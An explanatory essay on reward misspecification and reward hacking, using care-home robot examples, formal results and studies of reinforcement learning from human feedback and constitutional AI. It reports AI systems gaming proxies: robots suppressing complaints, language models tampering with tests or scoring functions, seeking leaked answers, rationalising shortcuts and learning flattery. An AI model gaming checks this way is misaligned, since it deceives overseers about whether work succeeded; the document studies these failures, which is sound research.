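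*MoralityGym* (2026) may make such comparisons easier. It is a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, and it focuses on hierarchical moral alignment, where some moral demands take priority over others.

Researchers have begun to test whether moral rewards affect language models outside the setting the rewards were written for. In 2025, Tennant's group used moral rewards to fine-tune a language model as it played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy it had acquired earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games. Those games were similar to the one it trained on, so this is a fairly easy test.

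*Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model on games that involved only numbers, with no moral language, reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction occurred only with repeated public goods games, in which members of a group choose how much to contribute to a common fund, and not with two-player reciprocity games. A designer would have had little reason to expect this difference before fine-tuning. The complexity of the training environment also had to match the model's ability.

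In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant (2025) accepts that rewards fixed in advance are too simple and inflexible to suit every user. Tennant proposes keeping these rewards as a foundation that people can inspect, and adding reward models that learn individual users' moral preferences.

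## What happens when the reward is almost right?

A reward can match the designer's goal in nearly every case and still lead to terrible behaviour. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible policies. For 999 of them, the reward equals the score the designer intended, which lies between 0 and 10. The last policy should score −50, but a mistake in the formula gives it a reward of 11. Random choice would select this policy one time in a thousand, but a learning algorithm that works perfectly selects it every time because it has the highest reward.

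An almost-right reward can lead to reward hacking, where the agent does well by the proxy reward used in training but fails the intended goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A better learning algorithm would probably have found this strategy sooner. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the algorithm.

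### A robot rewarded for fewer complaints

Suppose a care home wants its robot to reduce residents' distress. Distress is hard to measure, so the home deducts 1 point from the robot's score for each complaint that residents enter on a tablet. The score the home intends would deduct 1 point for each distressing incident. In an ordinary week there are 100 such incidents, and residents report 30% of them.

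| Policy | Incidents | Share reported | Proxy reward | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the ordinary rounds | 100 | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Comfort upset residents promptly | 60 | 30% | −18 | −60 |
| Tell residents that complaints get nurses into trouble | 110 | 10% | −11 | −110 |
| Leave the tablet out of reach | 150 | 2% | −3 | −150 |

The policy that scores best on the proxy scores worst on the intended measure, and whether the robot finds it depends on how much it searches. Suppose that in each trial the robot has a 1 in 10 chance of trying to comfort people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of discouraging them, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving the tablet. Otherwise it does its ordinary rounds. After all the trials, it keeps whichever policy led to the fewest complaints.

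| Trials | Policy it most likely keeps | Average complaints | Average incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Comfort | 22 | 74 |
| 100 | Comfort | 17 | 65 |
| 1,000 | Discourage | 13 | 92 |
| 10,000 | Discourage | 10 | 114 |
| 1,000,000 | Move the tablet | 3 | 150 |

Real algorithms search less blindly than this, but the pattern is common. The proxy works well for the first hundred trials, so the manager has good reason to trust it. After that, distress rises while complaints keep falling, so the manager can't see the problem from a chart of complaints. The home could add a large penalty for moving the tablet, but the highest-scoring remaining policy would then be to discourage complaints.

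### Which proxies are impossible to hack?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy $\hat r$ and a true reward $r^*$ hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite ways:

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat r} > V^{\pi'}_{\hat r} \quad \text{and} \quad V^{\pi}_{r^*} < V^{\pi'}_{r^*}.$$

In the care home, comforting residents and discouraging complaints are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never make things worse.

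Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, which is hacking. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because the reward never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more.

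The proxy stops being harmless once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are rewards that score all policies the same, which are useless for training. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

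A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so a small change in the policy changes the return smoothly. If two reward functions weigh anything differently, some small change to the policy will raise one return and lower the other. When the list of policies is finite, there are gaps between them, and there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

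Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is very strict. In almost any realistic ward, a designer who sets the penalty for waking a patient to 71 instead of the correct 70 has written a hackable proxy, though the mistake may do almost no damage. The definition also counts policies that training would never find, so a proxy can be hackable without anyone ever seeing it hacked.

### Values left out of the reward

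*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage can result when a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

For example, a robot might divide ten hours a day between tidying rooms and keeping residents company, with each activity worth the square root of the hours spent on it. At first it spends two hours tidying and eight on company, for a total value of $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{8} \approx 4.24$. If the home rewards only tidying, the robot shifts hours from company to tidying. The total value first rises, because the rooms did need more tidying, and reaches 4.47 at five hours each. It then falls back to 4.24 at eight hours of tidying and to 3.16 at ten, when residents get no company.

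Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete reward eventually pushes total value below any given level. This holds for any choice of included attributes and any optimisation method, but it needs two main assumptions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Hours of company can't fall below zero, so the loss in the example stops at 3.16, but residents' trust in the home might fall much further.

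### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

Neither result explains why a sensible designer chooses a bad proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests that designers imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. Formally, the proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

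Complaints track distress closely during ordinary rounds, because residents report 30% of incidents whatever the robot does. The correlation breaks down when the robot does something that rarely happened before, such as moving the tablet. In another example, a robot meant to water tomatoes instead stands in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

Unlike the stricter definition, this one excludes trivial errors. But what counts as hacking under it depends on the base policy. If the home's staff had always neglected the residents, a robot that neglected them slightly less would not count as hacking its reward, however many complaints it suppressed.

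### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward and scored the resulting behaviour by the true reward.

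In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size because the larger networks found a different kind of policy. In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a motorway with a slight slowdown. Large networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road forever, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left a few passengers stuck.

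Most of the proxies had looked reasonable. Only one correlated negatively with the true reward, and reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was clearly positive. Other kinds of capability had similar effects in some tasks. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

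Four of the nine faulty rewards did no such harm, so a mistake in a reward doesn't always matter. In one Riverraid task, larger networks did better by both measures. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real designers have this problem.

### How experts write rewards

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, write a reward for a simple game. The goal is for an agent on a small grid to be free of hunger for as many steps as possible. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose an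 algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been perfect. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants used a more complicated reward. Of all participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

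The most common cause was judging each situation separately. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers rank the four situations quite sensibly by how pleasant they are, but an agent rewarded this way learns to stay at the water and drink forever. It collects 0.3 per step there without risk, whereas after a nine-step walk to the food it would have only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of still not being thirsty. In the study, 83% of participants reasoned about single situations like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

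Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely changed which ones worked best.

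The study covers only one game, and an hour is not long, but the game has just four numbers to set and a goal that nobody disputes. A nurse or engineer who gives points when a patient is comforted and deducts them when a patient is frightened is also judging single situations, and could make the same mistake.

### What current models do

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that write programs. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for code that passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software, just as a lack of complaints is a proxy for satisfied residents.

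Models do hack such proxies. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined unusually high scores by OpenAI's o3. When its staff read every run in three groups of tasks, they found many more attempts to hack than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts had failed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the leaked answers from a programming environment and gave leading models unseen problems. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

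Reinforcement learning seems to contribute to specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the work. In 72% of the episodes with hacking, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

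Greater ability made things worse for the traffic networks, but *SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite for language models. It gives models a specification and some visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests of things the specification already implies. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, though it never reached zero. Part of that gap may reflect poor programming instead of hacking, since a weak model can pass the visible tests and still misunderstand the task. The comparison with the traffic networks is also imperfect, because Pan and colleagues trained every network on the faulty reward itself, whereas finished language models differ in much besides size.

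Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026) that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low rate can depend on how hard the tasks are. Thaman found that models that almost never hacked on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

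*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of reward hacking and rates their evidence as consistent but weak. It concludes that whether models would behave this way under natural conditions is still uncertain. Both studies concern software, where a hidden test can expose reward hacking, and neither used a reward for ethical conduct.

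### Treating the reward as evidence

One remedy is inverse reward design, in which the agent takes its written reward $\tilde r$ only as evidence about the true one, $r^*$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, V^{\tilde\pi}_{r^*}\right),$$

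where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that $\tilde r$ leads to in training and $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for $r^*$. Candidates that would have led to the same behaviour in training come out equally likely, apart from any difference in their prior probability.

Suppose the care home's designer tested the robot in a simulation where residents always reported 30% of incidents. There, −1 per complaint and −0.3 per incident amount to the same reward, so the robot can't tell which one the designer meant. In the real home, they differ:

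| Policy | If complaints matter | If distress matters | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Comfort | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| Discourage complaints | −11 | −33 | −33 |
| Move the tablet | −3 | −45 | −45 |

A cautious robot that chooses the policy with the best worst case will comfort the residents even though nobody told it to leave the tablet alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid called Lavaland. The designer had prepared a robot for dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took its reward literally often drove into the lava, but one that used inverse reward design largely avoided it, even when it had no built-in way to recognise lava. The second robot did less well when a classifier first sorted everything it saw into the familiar terrain types.

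A robot made cautious by this method avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Like the hospital robot that weighed two definitions of harm, it can't infer a goal that is missing from its list of candidates.

Booth and colleagues' results partly support the method, because many experts' rewards worked in easy layouts but failed in harder ones. But 17% of participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, so those rewards were poor evidence from the start. Many of the participants' mistakes also had the same cause, while the method treats a designer's errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors for later work.

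### Staying near known behaviour

In the care home, stopping after about 100 trials gave the best result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions several proposals of this kind, which limit how hard a machine optimises. It is difficult to know when to stop, because the complaints keep falling after that point.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. They measure the departure with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often does things that were rare before. If the proxy reward improves by $g$ standard deviations, they prove that the true reward improves by at least

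$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With a correlation of $r = 0.8$ and a proxy improvement of $g = 1$, a divergence of 1 guarantees a true improvement of 0.5. At a divergence of 4 the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. The theorem also requires the new policy to do nothing that the base policy never does. If nobody in the home had ever moved a tablet, even a perfect correlation would guarantee nothing about a robot that did.

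The penalty worked well in their tests. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with best penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

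In the insulin task, a penalty that compared only the choice of action in each situation gave no improvement over the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin each time adds up to dangerous blood sugar. A penalty that compared the situations the patient ended up in worked much better.

However, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the strength of each penalty by checking results against the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. The penalty can also limit improvement. In the pandemic row, the penalised policy captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Similarly, if a home's staff have always ignored complaints, a robot that stays close to their behaviour will improve little.

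### Testing and correcting

A designer can also watch what the robot does and change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work even if every version of the reward is incomplete. The designer rewards whatever matters most at the moment and revises the reward as conditions change. In the tidying example, the home would stop rewarding extra tidying at five hours. Their guarantee assumes that the robot wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a repaired reward will not lead to a policy worse than the reference policy.

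All this depends on noticing the problem. If a robot discourages a complaint in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of missing it. Automatic detection is also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. METR's methods of finding suspicious runs had a very high rate of false alarms, so people had to check the flagged runs.

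Tests also use scores, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a scoring function must capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming. The care home would learn little by judging its robot by the number of complaints. It would learn more by having someone the robot can't influence ask a random sample of residents how they are.

Asking a model to behave may not help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% of runs with a request to use only methods the task's designer had likely intended.

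### Are ethical goals harder to put into a proxy?

Getting a reward exactly right is hard outside ethics too. Half of Booth's participants failed when writing a reward for a hungry agent on a grid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts between people, which almost never cover every situation because writing a complete one is impossible or too expensive. It concludes that perfect rewards are routinely unattainable as well.

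Some features of ethical goals make a good proxy harder to find. Programmers can run hidden tests on software, but nobody can run such a test on a resident who has learned not to complain. The evidence comes from the people the robot affects, so the robot can change the evidence without changing the facts it is meant to show. Customer satisfaction scores have the same weakness, so ethical goals differ from other goals in degree.

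People also disagree about which reward is the true one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues took the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true goal, with a poorer patient in mind. The larger networks lowered the risk but counted as failures because they gave more insulin, which cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of simulation with health as the true goal and a proxy that put more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that spent more to keep a patient safer could therefore fail in one study and succeed in the other, and optimisation theory offers no way to decide which patient's priorities should count.

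Skalse and colleagues suggest that ethical and ordinary goals are harder to separate than they seem. A reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, is also a proxy for everything else its designer values, and their theorem implies that it will almost always be hackable. A designer who never thinks about ethics could still build a cleaning robot that knocks over an old man in its way.

Mistakes about ethical goals also often do more harm. An engineer can restart a simulation after a traffic jam, but no one can undo the months a resident has spent afraid to complain. This is a reason to use a more cautious method and accept slower improvement, even where the proxy is no worse than usual.

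## Can the reward come from people's judgements or written principles?

The care home's count of complaints was a poor reward because a designer had to choose a measurable stand-in for distress and chose badly. The home could instead try to learn a reward from what good carers do or from people's judgements of the robot's conduct, or have a language model grade that conduct against principles written in ordinary English. The designer would no longer write the formula, but people would still have many decisions to make before training could start.

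### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, use a well-known version by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which works roughly like this:

1. The designer lists features that might matter, such as steps taken and patients woken, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$.
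2. The algorithm counts how often each feature occurs in recordings of the expert, with later occurrences discounted.
3. It guesses some weights, finds the best policy for them, and makes the same counts for that policy.
4. It adjusts the weights and repeats until the two sets of counts are close.

A policy's return is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by its weight. So a learner whose counts match the expert's earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. This holds only if the list in the first step includes everything the expert cares about. The algorithm also produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one by looking at how each resulting policy behaves.

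Suppose a nurse delivering medicine on the robot's ward always takes the long way, although the short way saves six steps and wakes a patient only one time in ten. If the nurse knows this and chooses well, we can infer that waking a patient is worse than walking 60 extra steps, without asking the nurse for a number.

But the nurse may wrongly believe that the short way always wakes someone. Then the same behaviour shows only that waking a patient is worse than six steps. Or the nurse may have learned the long way on the first day and never thought about it since.

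### Values and mistakes look the same from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can settle which explanation is right. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner covers everything that turns what the person wants into what the person does, including biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and for any reward function at all there is some planner that leads to that policy. These explanations all fit the nurse perfectly:

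| What the nurse wants | How the nurse chooses |
|---|---|
| Prompt deliveries and sleeping patients | Sensibly, with a few biases |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |
| To perform, at each moment, exactly the action the nurse does perform | By taking whatever is most rewarding right now |
| The opposite of the first row, including patients who wake up | By always picking the option that serves this aim worst |

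Most ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless or disappear once the observer has seen the expert act in enough different environments. This ambiguity remains even if the observer can predict everything the nurse will do.

The last three rows may seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations would not exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits the nurse already contains the nurse's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the second or third row, so neither can be much longer than the shortest explanation available. A realistic first row must also describe the nurse's biases and is probably longer than either. The fourth row is the first with two minus signs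 added, so it is barely longer than the first.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language is like that.

They conclude that the designer has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how they err that the algorithm cannot learn from observation. Wu and Lin made one when they assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time. Such assumptions can be reasonable, and people probably share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. But a designer who tells the algorithm that nurses walk past call lights because they are exhausted, not because they don't care, is already making part of the moral judgement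 that the algorithm was supposed to extract from the data.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on the video game Pac-Man, using a rule against eating ghosts as a stand-in for an ethical constraint. The player earns 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 500 if a ghost catches it and 1 for every step. After eating a special capsule, it can eat ghosts for a short time and earn 200 points for each, so playing well means eating ghosts.

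The agent learned the rule against eating ghosts, without being told it, from 100 demonstrations by a player that followed it. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from these demonstrations. A policy trained on that reward averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and a score of 1,269. The maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370. A policy trained on the ordinary game scores averaged 1,676.

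A third component, the orchestrator, decides at every step which of the two policies to follow. It learns to maximise a mixture of the two rewards, and the designer sets the inferred reward's share. The agent ate many ghosts when that share was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate settings, the agent followed the ordinary policy until it had eaten a capsule, switched to the constrained policy while the ghosts were edible, then switched back. The researchers chose this design over adding the two rewards together because it lets an observer see which policy the agent is following at any moment.

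The demonstrations came from a program, though. Noothigattu and colleagues trained it with a hand-written penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. So the experiment shows the algorithm can recover a constraint someone had already put into numbers. They also gave the algorithm four features, including the number of ghosts eaten. If people gave the demonstrations and the constraint were kindness, somebody would have to supply a feature for kindness, which is the explication problem again.

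The inferred reward was also less accurate than the agent's behaviour suggests. It made eating one ghost about as bad as missing 340 dots, while the reward that produced the demonstrations made it as bad as missing 100 at most. The difference hardly matters in this maze, because either penalty is enough to keep the agent away from ghosts. In a game where sparing a ghost meant giving up 200 dots, the agent would spare it even though the original reward favours eating it.

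Knoks and Slavkovik object to the phrase "ethical values" in the title of a 2019 version of the work. The inferred reward covers dots, winning and losing as well as ghosts, so it mixes the game's aims with the intended moral penalty. They argue that nobody can call the resulting policy moral or immoral, because there is no separate moral reward to judge it by.

This objection is stronger for other systems than for this one. This system has only four features, so anyone can see that the weight for eating ghosts is large and negative. A neural network that had learned the reward from raw images would have no such weight to read. Demonstrations by people will nearly always blend aims in this way. For example, a considerate nurse is usually also trying to deliver the medicine.

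### Learning from comparisons

A designer can also ask people for their judgements instead of observing their behaviour. Leike and colleagues propose training a reward model on a user's feedback, then using its scores to train the agent. They assume that a model can learn what users intend from enough examples, as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs although nobody has defined the visual difference. They also assume that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. If both assumptions hold, users can train an agent to do things they can't do themselves, and they needn't give feedback on every step, because the reward model scores the rest.

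Raters find it hard to keep their scores consistent, so developers of language models usually show them two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each reply $y$ to a message $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

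$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

If 80% of people prefer $A$, its score is higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. The reward model is a neural network that takes a message and a reply and outputs a score. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability the formula gives to the choices people made.

The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes replies with better scores than expected more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the quantity to maximise is

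$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Wu and Lin also used, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The Bradley–Terry formula adds ethical assumptions of its own, because it calculates how much better one reply is from how many people prefer it. Suppose that 95% of patients prefer a reply that uses their name to one that doesn't, and 60% prefer a reply that admits a mistake with their medicine to one that hides it. The first difference is worth $\ln 19$, or 2.94 points, and the second is worth $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. If the effects add up, a reply that uses the patient's name and hides the mistake will score higher than one that admits the mistake but leaves out the name. Few of the patients would think that names matter seven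 times as much as honesty, but they were never asked how much each difference matters.

The formula also determines only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A rater who finds both replies unacceptable still has to pick one, and the record looks the same as if both were good. Some developers add a separate question about whether a reply is acceptable, and someone then has to define "acceptable" in writing.

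### An accurate reward model can still lead to a bad policy

Developers check a reward model by comparing it with human choices left out of its training data. A high score on this test does not guarantee that training on the reward model will lead to a good policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues show that for any one set of data that covers every possible behaviour, a small enough average error in the reward model does guarantee a good policy. But whatever error a developer decides to tolerate, there are realistic sets of data for which a reward model stays within that limit and the resulting policy is still very bad.

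A reward model with a small average error can still lead to bad behaviour, because the average covers the behaviour in the data and training changes that behaviour. Suppose a care home's chatbot tells residents that complaints get nurses into trouble in one reply out of 1,000. Every other reply deserves 0 points and gets 0. The intimidating reply deserves −5, but the reward model gives it 5. The average error is only 0.01, on a scale where the best and worst replies differ by 5, but a chatbot that maximises the score will intimidate residents every time.

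The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps less than one might hope, as Fluri and colleagues also prove. With the penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The share of intimidating replies rises from 0.1% to about 13% at $\beta = 1$ and to about 96% at $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ would keep the share low, but the chatbot would also learn little from the correct scores.

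A reward model can also be accurate only for the agent it was trained alongside. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues took reward models that had worked for their original agents and used them to train new agents from scratch, which could fail. People had given feedback on what the first agent did, and a new agent may try things the first one never did. A developer who uses last year's reward model to train this year's chatbot runs the same risk.

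### Is approval the same as rightness?

Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, and regard their method as neutral about ethics. In practice, someone has to hire the raters and tell them what to look for. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other on roughly 73% of comparisons. The researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same contractor could reverse a verdict without changing any moral opinion.

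Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did the opposite in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), mostly letting their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This approach comes closest to Kaas's hope that a grader can recognise an ethical quality nobody has defined. It also means the definition is whatever those particular crowdworkers happened to share.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, doubt that any choice of raters could be enough. People's approval of something doesn't show that it is right. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter and soon repeated their racist remarks. Choosing better people is hard, since many biases are unconscious, and studies have found professional ethicists' judgements as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as anyone else's. Kim and colleagues conclude that designers need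 independently justified principles even to decide which data to train on.

They propose instead using a principle from moral philosophy, written in logic, to turn each planned action into a factual question that machine learning helps to answer. For example, the principle might permit a robot to take the staff lift to save time only if the lift would still save time when every robot with the same reason took it. That depends on traffic, which a model can learn about from data without anyone having to approve of the action.

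People's approval can be evidence of what is right even though they sometimes approve of the wrong thing. A reward only needs their judgements to be right often enough in the cases that training will reach, and most people's judgements about insulting a patient are presumably right. Mistaken approval matters more when raters share a bias, because extra raters then repeat the error, and when the agent can earn approval without deserving it. For instance, raters sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one, so a model trained on their choices can learn to flatter.

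Consulting a wider group of people helps with fairness, though not with truth. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some proposals contradicted each other, and at least one, that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs, was hardly serious. The developers filtered the list and rewrote the statements that had enough support across different opinion groups into a form they could use for training. In another study, choosing principles without knowing how these would affect them personally made participants more concerned about the worst-off.

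### From a written principle to a number

Those principles were meant for a language model to apply. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a list of principles in ordinary language takes over much of the raters' work. He and colleagues set out the procedure in two phases. In the first, the developer trains a model by imitation:

1. A model trained only to be helpful replies to requests, many of them harmful.
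2. A copy of the model criticises each reply in the light of one principle, picked at random from the list.
3. The model rewrites the reply, and the cycle repeats with other principles.
4. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten replies.

Reinforcement learning begins in the second phase. The new model writes two replies to each request, and a grader model judges which better fits a randomly chosen principle. As with human raters, the verdicts train a reward model, whose scores train the language model. In Anthropic's original experiments, the grader's verdicts covered only harmlessness, and comparisons about helpfulness still came from people.

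In an early account, Anthropic gave two practical reasons for the method: anyone can read the principles, and fewer people have to look at disturbing text all day.

A developer can also skip the comparisons and have the grader score each reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). If $c_j$ is 1 when the grader finds that a reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the number of points for that criterion, the reward is

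$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y),$$

possibly divided by a constant. This is the weighted sum that a designer might have written by hand, except that the features are now sentences and a language model decides when they apply.

Suppose a frightened patient asks a hospital chatbot whether a nurse is coming, and the nurse won't be free for an hour. One possible reply says so and offers to phone a relative. Another says that the nurse will be there in a minute, and makes the same offer. The hospital's rubric has three criteria:

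| Criterion | Points | Honest reply | Comforting lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth about the wait | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Offers practical help | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harms the patient | −8 | 0 if harm means injury, −8 if it includes distress | 0 |
| Total | | 8 or 0 | 3 |

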